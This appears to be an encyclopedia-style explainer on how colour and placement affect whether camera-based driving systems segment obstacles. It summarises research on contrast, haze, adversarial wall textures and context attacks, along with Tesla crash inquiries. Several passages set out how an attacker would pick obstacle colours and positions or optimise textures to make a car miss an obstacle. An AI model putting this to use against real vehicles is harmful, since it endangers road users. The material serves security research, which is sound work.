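# Adversarial obstacles and camera segmentation in autonomous driving: the effects of colour and placement

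## How does a camera-based car find an obstacle?

An adversarial obstacle is a physical object whose colour, surface or position someone has chosen to make a car's camera system fail to mark it as an obstacle or misjudge its distance. Examples include a crate deliberately coloured the same grey as the asphalt to fool the camera, and a parked van covered in a computer-generated pattern for the same purpose. The subject draws on computer vision and computer security, and researchers have published far more on computed patterns than on plainly coloured objects. Both kinds of obstacle affect the same chain of hardware and software, from the lens to the brakes.

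*AD-SAM* (Patel, Camarena and colleagues, 2025) divides an automated driving system into perception, planning and control. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, planning picks a path through them, and control operates the steering and brakes. The ego vehicle is the automated car under test, whose cameras supply the images. Many automated cars also carry radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), but a camera-only car must use images to work out both what an object is and how far away it is.

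### From light to pixels

The image that reaches the software already differs from the scene. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) describe in *SoK* how light from the road passes through one or more lenses and falls on a sensor array. The more light an object emits or reflects, the higher the value at its place in the array. The array's elements cannot tell colours apart, so a mosaic of colour filters covers them. In the common Bayer pattern, each two-by-two block has one red, one blue and two green filters. The automotive industry also uses variants such as RCCC, in which three of every four elements are clear and respond to light of any colour. A camera of that type records mostly brightness, so an object that differs from the road only in hue will lose much of its contrast.

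An image signal processor then fills in the missing colour values at each pixel, reduces the number of bits per pixel, and may correct colour and tone or remove noise. Later software can adjust the exposure for the next images. The pixel values of a painted crate therefore depend on sun, shadow, the filter mosaic and processing as well as on the paint. Whoever places the crate controls only its paint and position.

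### From pixels to classes

Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel of an image. The pixels that a network assigns to one class or object form a mask. AD-SAM, which Patel and colleagues built for driving scenes, follows the usual steps. Its dimensions show roughly how a small object is represented as the network processes the image.

The input is an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. An encoder turns it into successively coarser grids of numbers. One of AD-SAM's two encoders is ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network that slides small windows of learned weights across the image. Its grids measure 256 × 256, 128 × 128, 64 × 64 and 32 × 32 cells, so each cell in the last grid covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels. The count of numbers per cell rises from 256 in the first grid to 2,048 in the last, and these numbers describe the block and its surroundings.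 A decoder then enlarges the coarsest grid in steps, mixing the finer grids back in to recover edges. The network then computes 19 scores, one per class, for each cell of a 256 × 256 grid, interpolates them to full size and gives each pixel the class with the highest score.

This last step discards the margin between the scores. Suppose a pixel on a cardboard box scores 4.1 for road, 3.8 for car, 2.0 for pavement, and far below zero for everything else. The usual way to convert scores into probabilities is the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Here it gives about 54% for road and 40% for car. The system still labels the pixel as road, and unless it also passes on the probabilities, the planner receives no information about how close the result was.

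Those scores can depend only on what lies within the receptive field, the region of the input image that can influence one output. One 3 × 3 convolution has a receptive field of 3 × 3 pixels, two in a row reach 5 × 5, and every halving of the resolution doubles the reach of each layer after it. In a deep network, the field extends well past the edges of a distant object. *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (Kerssies, Cavagnero et al., 2025) instead uses a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and relates every patch to every other. The transformer's receptive field is therefore the whole image from the first layer on. With either design, the label of a crate depends partly on the road, shadows and cars around it, and a printed pattern can change the labels of pixels that it does not cover.

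Many recent networks propose a set of masks and give each one a class, or the label "no object", which removes the mask, instead of labelling pixels one at a time. *The Missing Point in Vision Transformers for Universal Image Segmentation* (2025) identifies classifying the masks as the weakness of this design. On ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, a leading model scored 62.9% in mean IoU (explained below), and the score rose to 87% when its masks were given the correct classes. A network may outline an obstacle well and still give it the wrong class.

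A segmentation network learns only the classes in its training data, as *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) points out, so it may assign an unfamiliar object on the road to one of them. One simple remedy in the paper's comparison is to flag pixels where even the most likely class has a low probability. The obstacle score is one minus that probability, so the cardboard-box pixel above would score 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. Objects from familiar classes can also be obstacles. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fallen tree, which is classed as vegetation and is an obstacle only because it lies across the road. A system therefore needs both an object's class and its position relative to the road.

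### From classes to the brakes

The planner needs information about where the car can go. The single-camera package in *Single-Eye View* (2026) segments the drivable surface and detects objects at the same time. In such a system, an obstacle can appear as a detected object, a hole in the drivable area, or both. The dangerous case is when the system labels an obstacle's pixels as road and also fails to detect it as an object.

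How large the obstacle appears follows from geometry. In a pinhole camera, the rays from the top and the foot of an object cross at the pinhole and form two similar triangles. The one in front has height H and length d, and the one behind has height h and length f. Hence h/f = H/d, or

h = f · H / d

where H is the object's height and d its distance, both in metres, f is the focal length in pixels, and h is the height of the object's image in pixels. Take a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a crate half a metre high. The crate is 10 pixels tall at 100 m, 20 pixels at 50 m and 100 pixels at 10 m. At 50 m it is shorter than a single cell of a grid with 32-pixel cells. If the software halves the image before segmentation, f halves and the crate shrinks to 10 pixels.

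Because of this relation, segmentation errors also cause distance errors. Software that is given the crate's true height can solve for d, but a mask that covers only 16 of the 20 rows would put the crate at 62.5 m instead of 50 m. A single image does not contain the true height, so camera-based cars use monocular depth estimation, in which a network predicts a distance for each pixel in a single camera image.

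The planner uses the drivable area, the objects and their distances to work out whether the path is clear, and the control system brakes or steers accordingly. AD-SAM takes about 200 milliseconds to process each image on a workstation graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m in that time, before it starts to brake.

### Why a high score can hide a missed obstacle

Researchers grade segmentation by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of predicted and true mask divided by their combined area:

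IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels that the network correctly assigns to a class, FP is the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN is the number in the class that it misses. Suppose an obstacle covers 400 pixels and the network labels 300 pixels as obstacle, of which 240 lie on the obstacle. Then TP is 240, FP is 60 and FN is 160, so the IoU is 240/460, or about 0.52. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average IoU over all classes.

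Benchmarks usually calculate intersection over union (IoU) from the pooled pixels of the whole test set. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) warned that this favours objects that cover a large area of the image. Their collection of street scenes from 50 cities, mostly German, remains a standard test for driving models. In an extreme case, a test set might contain eleven cars, one nearby that covers 40,000 pixels and ten distant ones that cover 400 pixels each. A network that labels the near car perfectly and misses the other ten would reach an IoU of 40,000/44,000, or 91%.

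Cordts and colleagues therefore added a second measure, iIoU, which weights each pixel by the average size of objects in its class, divided by the size of the object it belongs to. The average car in the example has 4,000 pixels, so a pixel of the near car counts as 0.1 and a pixel of a distant car counts as 10. The score falls to 4,000/44,000 (9%), or one car in eleven.

Coarse grids produce the same effect even when every label is right. In a control experiment, Cordts and colleagues took the human-drawn labels, shrank them by majority vote among neighbouring pixels, enlarged them again and scored the result. Shrinking by a factor of 8 gave an IoU of 90.7% but an iIoU of only 82.8%. At a factor of 32, the figures were 75.4% and 53.7%. The whole loss comes from resolution, and most of it falls on small objects. iIoU covers only people and vehicles, and the benchmark scores just 19 of its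 30 classes because the others are too rare, so a crate on the lane has no score of its own.

Tests with unfamiliar obstacles show a similar gap. On Lost&Found, a set of German road videos with small obstacles, one model by Rai and colleagues found 95% of the obstacle pixels while wrongly marking 6.2% of the other pixels, the lowest such rate in their comparison. Judging by the precision of random guessing, obstacles make up only about 0.7% of the pixels, so the model still marks roughly nine wrong pixels for every right one. On an overlap score that assesses each obstacle as a whole, whatever its size, the same model reached 15% and a much simpler method reached 46%.

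### How capable current models are

In 2016 the best model on Cityscapes had an mIoU of 67.1%. In 2025 *The Missing Point in Vision Transformers for Universal Image Segmentation* reported 87.4% for a combination of networks with 1.4 billion parameters that processed each image at several sizes. The figures come from different parts of the dataset, so the 20-point gain is approximate. A car also has to run its network many times a second on a computer that fits in the vehicle. *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation with Optimized RetinaNet Architectures for Embedded Automotive Systems* (2026) gives figures for one such computer, the Jetson Xavier NX.

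| Model | mIoU on Cityscapes | Images per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerssies and colleagues | 84.2% | 25 | H100, a data-centre processor |
| Patel and colleagues | 76.3% | 5 | RTX A6000, a workstation card |
| *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation with Optimized RetinaNet Architectures for Embedded Automotive Systems*, ResNet-50 version | 76.8% | 9.4 | Jetson Xavier NX |
| The same work, lightweight version | 74.1% | 28.9 | Jetson Xavier NX |

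On the vehicle-sized computer, tripling the speed lowered mIoU by less than three points. The loss on small objects may be larger than this average, for the reasons above. The embedded networks were also trained on images of 1,024 × 512 pixels, half the width and height of the Cityscapes originals.

Scores also fall on unfamiliar images. The model by Kerssies and colleagues drops from 84.2% on Cityscapes to 77.2% on driving images from other sources, and an earlier design in the same comparison drops from 83.3% to 69.4%. Cityscapes' makers deliberately left out heavy rain and snow. In *ClimaOoD* (2025), a benchmark of synthetic road scenes with unfamiliar objects, all four tested methods did worse in adverse weather than in clear conditions. None of these results involves a deliberate attempt to mislead the network.

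### What makes an object adversarial

Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, give the usual definition. An adversarial input is a correctly classified image x plus a small change δ that alters the network's answer, and the attacker looks for the smallest change that will do:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here f is the network, and ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, for instance as the number of altered pixels or the largest change to any one pixel. The attacker may accept any wrong answer or aim for a particular one, such as having a car labelled as road.

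Researchers disagree on why small changes are enough. One explanation that Guesmi and colleagues report starts from a linear score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each pixel value x is multiplied by a weight w. If the attacker shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises its term, the score rises by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). This total grows with the number of pixels, so many changes, each too faint to notice, can add up to a different class. A single flat colour shifts all the pixels of an object in the same way, so terms with opposite signs partly cancel. A plain crate therefore has to cause errors in another way, such as through low contrast with the road.

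Outside the laboratory the attacker can alter objects but not pixels, and the effect has to survive changes of distance, viewpoint, light and camera. It need not escape human notice. A coloured crate stands in full view, and the deliberate choice of its colour or place is what makes it adversarial. The evidence on physical attacks falls into three cases, which differ in what the attacker can vary and in what the car can hit:

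- An ordinary object in a chosen colour and place, such as a grey crate on grey asphalt. The attacker has only a few quantities to vary. The object is solid, so a miss can end in a collision with it.
- An object with an optimised surface. It is just as solid, but an algorithm has computed its pattern, often from thousands of separate values, to make a network err. Kühr and colleagues cite work on three-dimensional objects of this type that networks misclassify from various viewing angles.
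- A flat patch on a road or sign, usually a printed image or a sticker. A car can drive over a patch on the road without harm. The danger lies in what the pattern does to the rest of the image, for example when a sign gets the wrong class or a real obstacle nearby loses its mask.

Kühr and colleagues sort attacks on car cameras into eight classes, one of which covers printed images, stickers and 3D-printed objects. No class is specific to plainly coloured objects. A success rate for patches is therefore weak evidence about crates, because an attacker can optimise far less on a crate, and the crate itself has to go undetected rather than disrupt the detection of something else.

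### Attacker knowledge and closed-loop tests

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, as Guesmi and colleagues define it, the attacker has the network's architecture, parameters and training data, and can calculate how each pixel affects each score. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the network's outputs, or only the car's behaviour. The attacker can query the network many times, train a substitute on the outputs and attack the substitute, hoping that the attack also works on the original. A simpler black-box attack with plain objects is to put out crates in several colours and watch whether the car slows down.

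The segmentation scores above all come from fixed images or recorded video, where the network's output does not affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the car's decisions change what its camera records next. This difference matters because one missed frame rarely determines whether the car hits an obstacle. If the car fails to brake for the half-metre crate at 50 m, the crate grows from 20 pixels to 50 in the image by the time the car is 20 m away, so the network has more chances to detect it and the task is easier. Whether a later detection leaves enough room to stop depends on the car's speed and braking.

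Recorded video can at least show whether a network's mask of an obstacle flickers from frame to frame. Rai and colleagues measured the share of an obstacle's pixels that a network marks in every frame of a clip. They combined this with the same figure for the background, so that a network could not score well by marking everything. The best method on Lost&Found scored 54 out of 100. A flickering mask may still be enough for a car to stop, or it may delay braking too long. A recording cannot show which, because the car in it follows the same path whatever the network finds.

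## Why does an obstacle's colour affect whether it is segmented?

An obstacle's colour affects segmentation in two ways. It determines how sharply the obstacle's outline stands out from the surrounding road, and it may resemble a colour the network learned to associate with a class, such as the grey of asphalt or the green of a hedge. The evidence on ordinary objects mostly concerns outlines. Experiments on learned colours and textures have used optimised surfaces or altered the whole image.

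### Measuring contrast

Weber contrast compares the luminance of an object with that of its background. Luminance is the amount of visible light that a surface sends towards the camera.

C = (O − B) / B

An object's contrast with its background is (O − B)/B, where O is the object's luminance and B is the background's. Under equal lighting, luminance is proportional to the share of light that a surface reflects. If asphalt reflects 10% of the light, a grey crate that reflects 12% has a contrast of 0.2, and a white crate that reflects 80% has a contrast of 7. A perfectly black crate has a contrast of −1, the lowest possible value.

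Weber contrast ignores hue. CIELAB, a standard colour space, describes a colour by its lightness L* (from 0 to 100), its position a* between green and red, and its position b* between blue and yellow. The difference between two colours is the straight-line distance between them:

ΔE = √((ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²)

By a common estimate, people notice colour differences of about 2.3 units or more. The example asphalt has a lightness of 38 and no hue, so a* and b* are both zero. The table compares it with three crates, the last of which is brick red (a* = 40, b* = 25).

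| Crate on asphalt | Weber contrast | CIELAB distance |
|---|---|---|
| Grey, reflects 12% | 0.2 | 3 |
| White, reflects 80% | 7 | 54 |
| Red, as bright as the asphalt | 0 | 47 |

A person would see the red crate at once, although it has no brightness contrast. A camera whose filter mosaic has mostly clear elements would lose much of the colour difference. CIELAB also describes human vision, and a network may respond more or less strongly to a given colour difference depending on its training. CIELAB distance is therefore only a rough guide to what a network can detect.

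A crate painted the same colour as the road may still not match it in the image, because the crate's vertical side and the horizontal road can receive different amounts of light. If the side receives half as much light as the road, it has a contrast of −0.5 with the asphalt. The attacker could compensate with paint that reflects 20% of the light, twice as much as the asphalt. But if the sun then moves so that the side receives as much light as the road, the same paint has a contrast of +1. Even when the side matches the road, the crate's top, corners and shadow usually leave some edges visible.

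### How haze removes contrast

Haze weakens the light that arrives from a surface and adds scattered light of its own. In the standard model, which Harald Koschmieder published in 1924, an object at distance d has the apparent luminance

O(d) = O·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd))

The coefficient β describes how quickly the haze removes light with distance, and A is the luminance of the haze itself, as seen at the horizon. The road beside the crate follows the same equation with B in place of O. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the scattered light:

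O(d) − B(d) = (O − B)·e^(−βd)

Engineers often define the visual range as 3/β, the distance at which about 5% of the difference remains. For a visual range of 100 m, β is 0.03 per metre, so about 55% of the difference between crate and road remains at 20 m and 22% at 50 m.

Weber contrast falls faster still, because the scattered light also brightens the background. If the haze has a luminance of 100 on a scale where the asphalt has 10 and the grey crate 12, then at 50 m the road appears at 79.9 and the crate at 80.4. Their contrast drops from 0.2 to less than 0.006. In an image with 255 equal steps between black and the brightness of the haze, the two would differ by about one step. The white crate keeps a contrast of about 0.2 at 50 m, as much as the grey crate has in clear air.

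Software can stretch the contrast, but to recover from a loss of this size it has to multiply every difference by about 4.5, which also multiplies the sensor's noise.

### Weak edges and the erasing method

The filters in a network's first layers respond largely to differences between neighbouring pixels. A simple edge filter subtracts the left pixel from the right one. On the luminance scale above, in clear air, it would give 2 at the side of the grey crate and 70 at the side of the white one. Cracks, repairs and shadows on the road also produce small differences, so the network may not be able to tell a value of 2 apart from them. Low contrast therefore makes a miss more likely but not certain, because a deep network can still add up many weak responses along a straight edge.

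Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, built a detector on the explicit assumption that obstacles look different from the road surface. They tested it on photographs of ordinary objects, without optimised patterns. The method has four steps:

1. PSP-Net, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, finds the drivable area.
2. A second network erases a square of road up to 200 pixels wide and fills the gap from the surrounding 400 × 400 pixels, a technique called inpainting. Neighbouring squares overlap by 70%, so that at least one is likely to cover the whole obstacle. If part of the obstacle stays visible, the network may simply redraw the rest.
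3. The software averages the overlapping squares and gives more weight to those whose centre lies close to the pixel in question. The result is an image of the road with its obstacles mostly gone.
4. A third network compares this image with the original and gives each pixel an obstacle score. Lis and colleagues trained it on Cityscapes photographs after pasting people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs onto the road.

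A grey crate on grey asphalt is a hard case for this design. The inpainted road would closely resemble the crate, so the comparison would detect little except edges, shading and shadow.

Lis and colleagues collected 105 daylight images from six scenes and 55 images from a snowfall, and tested versions of the method with parts removed or replaced. They scored each version by average precision, the share of marked pixels that belong to obstacles, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. A perfect detector scores 100.

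| Version | Daylight | Snowfall |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7 | 55.3 |
| No inpainting | 81.9 | 31.7 |
| Plain colour differences in place of the trained comparison | 15.3 | 28.8 |
| No added noise in training | 77.7 | 65.7 |
| PSP-Net alone | 13.4 | 0.3 |

PSP-Net on its own did badly, although the measure favours graded scores over yes-or-no masks. In example images from Lis and colleagues, the network labels obstacles as road even though a person can see them.

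Plain colour differences scored low, which shows that contrast alone is a poor sign of an obstacle. The inpainting is never perfect, and road markings and surface texture also differ from the inpainted version, so the trained comparison has to learn which differences matter. It scored 81.9 in daylight even without an inpainted image, so most of its success there came from the appearance of the original photograph. Contrast could still be the cue, since the network can compare an object with the road next to it. Inpainting helped far more in the snow, where it raised the score by almost 24 points.

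The snowfall results fit with poor visibility hiding obstacles, but they cannot isolate the effect of contrast, because snowflakes in the air also caused false alarms and a water drop on the lens could cover part of the picture. Lis and colleagues added noise to the training images so that the detector would not react to every rough patch of asphalt. The noise raised the detector's score by seven points in daylight but lowered it by ten in the snow, perhaps because a detector that ignores fine texture also ignores faint obstacles.

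Shadows caused another type of failure. In one case, PSP-Net classified an obstacle next to a vehicle's shadow as background outside the road, so the detector never examined that spot. Lis and colleagues argue that the car would still be safe, because it only drives where the software has found road.

### Colours and textures that a network associates with a class

A segmentation network also learns what each class usually looks like, so what it recognises as road depends partly on the asphalt in its training images. Lis and colleagues' comparison includes a method that flags pixels where a segmentation network is uncertain about the class. It scored 61.2 on the validation images of a Lost&Found benchmark, whose streets resemble those in Cityscapes, and 11.7 on the new daylight images with other road surfaces. The obstacles also differed between the two sets, but Lis and colleagues attribute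 much of the drop in such methods' scores to unfamiliar road textures, which the methods treat as anomalies.

The same could apply to cars in unusual colours. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) recorded the type and colour of more than 50,000 vehicles in public driving datasets, along with attributes of more than 90,000 people. They found very low diversity for most attributes and note that models have more difficulty learning categories with few examples. They did not test whether networks miss cars in rare colours more often, though this is plausible.

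An early digital attack, advSPADE, showed that changes in appearance can badly degrade segmentation when an attacker controls the entire image. In *Fooling Semantic Segmentation in One Step via Manipulating Nuisance Factors*, Shen, Mao and colleagues trained an image generator to redraw street scenes from their correct label maps. The generator could change the colour, lighting and texture of each car, road and building, but not its position. They trained it to produce realistic images that the target network segmented badly. This is a white-box attack because the training used the target network.

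Shen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network mislabelled more than 95% of the pixels in an image. On Cityscapes, their attack succeeded for 84.4% of images and took 0.25 seconds per image. Houdini, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison, succeeded for 80.4% and took 40 seconds per image. Houdini adds a faint pattern to the original photograph, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on the usual 0–255 scale. On ADE20K, which contains everyday scenes, the new attack's success rate fell to 57.7%.

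The redrawn scenes still made sense to people. In a test with 250 pairs of an image and a label map, paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk correctly judged whether the two matched in 94.4% of the Cityscapes cases. In another test, they preferred the redrawn image to the real photograph 49.2% of the time. Training the network on faintly perturbed images, a common defence, hardly helped, as its mean IoU on the redrawn scenes was still only 0.033.

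These results provide little evidence about a crate, because the generator changed the road, the sky and every object together and could have hidden fine patterns in any of them. Shen and colleagues did not test colour separately from lighting and texture, and they did not build or photograph a physical object.

The adversarial wall from 2022 comes closer to a physical obstacle. Suryanto, Larasati and colleagues, in *Adversarial Wall*, optimised a wall texture so that a network would label the wall as road. Their target was MaX-DeepLab, a transformer-based network trained on Cityscapes. They used the game engine Unreal Engine 4 to produce images of a wall at steps of 10 degrees in viewing angle and 5 metres in distance. Their software then did the following in each round of the optimisation:

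1. It repeated a small base texture across the wall and shifted, scaled and rotated the result to fit the camera's viewpoint.
2. It pasted this texture into the image wherever the wall was visible and left the rest of the scene unchanged.
3. It ran MaX-DeepLab and calculated an error that was large when the network gave the wall a low score for road. A second term penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels of the texture.
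4. It adjusted the texture in the direction that reduced the total error.

Suryanto and colleagues ran 10,000 passes through the training images, three quarters of the set. MaX-DeepLab labelled a normal wall correctly. It labelled an average of 74% of the wall's pixels as road when the optimised texture was pasted into the images, and 62% when the game engine rendered the texture with realistic light and materials. Viewing angle affected the result more than distance did.

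Suryanto and colleagues call the second setting "physical", but they did not print or photograph a wall. The percentages count pixels, not walls missed entirely, so when 62% of a wall is labelled as road, a planner might still stop for the other 38%. The experiment also did not test a plain asphalt-grey wall, which would have shown how much the optimised pattern added beyond matching the road's colour.

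### Is the colour of the road always the worst choice?

It might seem that an obstacle is hardest to detect when it matches the road exactly. This holds for a detector that depends only on contrast. An attacker who wants a segmentation network to label an obstacle as road needs something slightly different, namely a colour c that maximises the margin

m(c) = s_road(c) − max s_k(c)

Here s_road is the network's score for road on the obstacle's pixels, and the maximum runs over the scores s_k of all other classes. Matching the road's colour minimises the colour distance ΔE, but the margin depends on the learned weights and may not peak at the same colour. A network trained mostly on pale, dry asphalt might give a higher road score to a pale crate than to one that matches a dark, wet road exactly.

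A network can also give vivid objects the wrong class. If it has no class for crates, it may label a bright green one as vegetation and an orange one as a traffic sign. These errors still leave a hole in the drivable area, but the wrong label could matter if later software ignores that class or uses it to predict how the object will move. Other errors can hide the obstacle completely. Lis and colleagues counted both road and pavement as drivable, since unusual road surfaces can receive either label, so a crate mistaken for paving stones would not leave a hole in their set-up.

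Matching the road's colour is therefore a sensible first guess for an attacker, but another colour may be even harder to segment as an obstacle. The adversarial wall is only indirect evidence for this, because its texture was optimised for a high road score, with no requirement to resemble asphalt. None of these experiments varied the colour of a single plain object while keeping its position and the light constant. A direct test would do this, then vary colour and position together, because the background changes with position.

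### The white trailer in 2016

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under a semitrailer that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was controlling the car's speed and steering. Tesla said on 30 June 2016 that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky.

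That explanation is physically reasonable. On the luminance scale used earlier, a white panel with a value of 80 has a contrast of 7 against asphalt but only −0.2 against a sky with a value of 100. The trailer's height also mattered because it put the sky behind the panel.

The official findings focus on other causes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed its inquiry in January 2017 without identifying a defect. It noted that automatic emergency braking in cars of that period mainly addressed rear-end collisions and was not designed to work reliably when another vehicle crossed the car's path. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, found in September 2017 that Tesla's system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path and did not identify this one.

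The board listed the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. The trailer's colour was not listed. The board also criticised a design that let the driver disengage from driving for long periods. If the system could not handle crossing trucks, it might also have missed a dark trailer, so the collision is weak evidence for the effect of contrast.

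### The painted wall in 2025

In March 2025 the engineer and YouTube presenter Mark Rober published *Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?*, a video in which a Tesla Model Y drives through a polystyrene wall covered with a large picture of the road and landscape behind it. A second car, which had lidar, stopped in front of the wall. Elsewhere in the video, the Tesla hit a child-sized dummy in dense artificial fog.

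The picture is an extreme case of background matching, since every part of the wall has roughly the colour of the scene it hides. It is neither a plain colour nor a pattern optimised by an algorithm against a network. The match holds from only one viewpoint. When a car drives from 40 m to 20 m from the wall, every detail in the picture doubles in size, whereas a real tree that started 200 m away would appear only 11% larger. Only software that compares successive images could use this difference to detect the wall.

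Critics objected that Rober had tested Autopilot and not Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable driver-assistance software. They also pointed to footage in which Autopilot appeared to switch off just before the impact, and to the involvement of Luminar, which made the other car's lidar. Another YouTube presenter, Kyle Paul, soon repeated the test with FSD. A Model Y with older hardware did not stop for his wall until he braked, but a Cybertruck with newer hardware and software stopped by itself.

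These demonstrations had few runs and no published measurements. They show that particular Tesla systems failed to stop for a picture of the road, but they cannot establish how often this would happen, or whether segmentation, distance estimation or a later stage caused the failure.

### The US inquiry into reduced visibility

NHTSA is now investigating how FSD behaves when glare, fog or dust removes contrast from the whole scene. The inquiry concerns ordinary driving, not deliberately placed obstacles. It began on 17 October 2024 with a preliminary evaluation covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). The agency started from four crashes that Tesla had reported.

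NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed that stage, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. NHTSA also used Tesla's records to identify additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

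The suspected defect is in the software that should detect when the cameras' view is no longer clear enough. Tesla introduced this software when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and started work on an update in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that limits in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

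On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the agency must complete this step before it can pursue a recall, and is checking whether six more crashes are related.

NHTSA then sent Tesla a list of questions on 2 July 2026, with answers due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines "reduced visibility" as conditions that the car cannot clear itself and that prevent it from correctly classifying objects or the path ahead. General rain and darkness may fall outside the definition, because the car has wipers and headlights. Among other things, the agency asks why Tesla changed the warning for degraded vision from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

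Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the inquiry was still under way in October 2026. It mainly covers a crash on 13 October, in which a Tesla entered a closed California freeway at night and hit a parked police car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or established that poor visibility for the cameras played any part.

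In the July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the greatest distances at which its system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. If Tesla has these measurements, they would show how much range a production camera system loses when contrast falls. Tesla can ask the agency to keep them confidential.

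## How does an obstacle's position affect what is segmented?

An obstacle's position determines how many pixels it covers, what lies behind it in the image and which other objects it hides. Changing the position can also alter the labels of pixels far from the obstacle. An attacker can exploit these effects by moving the obstacle, without repainting it. The effects on size and background follow from geometry and apply to any object. Researchers have studied the effects on distant pixels mainly with optimised patterns, and the effects of hiding other objects mainly in detectors or whole driving systems.

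### Size in the image

By the pinhole formula, h = f·H/d, a box 0.5 m tall and 0.5 m wide is about 17 pixels on each side at 30 m and 8 pixels at 60 m if the focal length is 1,000 pixels. Its area in the image falls from about 280 pixels to 70.

On an encoder grid with 8-pixel cells, the box is about two cells tall at 30 m and one cell tall at 60 m. On a grid with 32-pixel cells, the box at 60 m fills only 7% of a cell, so that cell's values represent the box together with a much larger area of road. Finer grids keep more of the box's outline, but they come from earlier layers, whose smaller receptive fields provide less context for distinguishing a box from a repair in the asphalt.

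At this size, small shifts can affect how a box is segmented. A box aligned with the cell boundaries fills one cell, but if it moves sideways by 4 pixels, or 24 cm at 60 m, it fills half of each of two neighbouring cells. The overlapping windows of a convolutional network soften this effect, and the car's own movement shifts the box across the grid from frame to frame. An attacker could hardly rely on the effect, though it may be one reason why masks of small objects flicker.

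The attacker cannot fix the obstacle's distance either, because the car drives towards it, but can choose where it first comes into view. A box just past a bend is large and easy to segment when it appears, but the car has little room to react.

### The background behind the obstacle

Moving an obstacle sideways at the same depth leaves its size unchanged but can change its Weber contrast, because something lighter or darker may lie behind it. Take the grey crate that reflects 12% of the light:

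| Background | Light from background, relative to full sunlight | Weber contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlit asphalt | 10% | 0.2 |
| White lane marking | 50% | −0.76 |
| Asphalt in shade, crate still in the sun | 2.5% | 3.8 |

The paint is the same in all three cases. An attacker with only one colour of crate could therefore look for the place that matches it best.

The background also depends on the camera's height. If the camera is 1.5 m above a flat road, the line of sight over the top of a box 0.5 m tall meets the road 1.5 times as far away as the box. The box therefore appears against the road between 30 and 45 m away when the camera is 30 m from it, and between 10 and 15 m away when the camera is 10 m from it. A dark road repair that starts 8 m behind the box would be behind its top edge in the distant view but not in the close one. A box that matches its background from far away may stop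 matching as the car approaches, and a match that appears only at close range may come too late to hide the box. Objects taller than the camera extend above the horizon, so their upper parts appear against buildings, trees or sky, as the white trailer's did in the 2016 crash.

### How a change in one place alters labels elsewhere

A wide receptive field lets distant pixels influence an object's label. PSPNet, for instance, averages features over regions of several sizes. Suppose a network averages a feature over the whole image and uses that average in the score of every pixel. If a pattern covers 4% of the image and raises the feature there by 50, the average rises by 2. If the average has a weight of 0.2 in the score for road, that score rises by 0.4 at every pixel. A pixel on a car far from the pattern might have scored 4.1 for car and 3.8 for road. Its road score is now 4.2, so the network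 labels it as road although nothing near it has changed.

Networks use such context because it usually helps. For example, water in an image makes an unclear shape more likely to be a boat (Mirsky, 2021, *IPatch*). An attacker can imitate this context.

Nakka and Salzmann, in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, measured how far this influence reaches. They attacked segmentation networks with white-box access and altered digital Cityscapes photographs, not physical objects. They defined a set of pixels M that the attack could change and a separate set F whose labels it should change. M covered static things such as roads and buildings, and F covered moving objects such as cars and pedestrians. The attack then searched for a change δ, confined to M, that would

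minimise Σ_F J(target label, output) + Σ_rest J(original label, output)

J is an error that is small when the network's output matches the given label. The sum over F pushes each pixel of a moving object towards the nearest background label, such as road. The other sum preserves the remaining labels, so the result still looks like a plausible street. More than 98% of the pixels outside F kept their labels.

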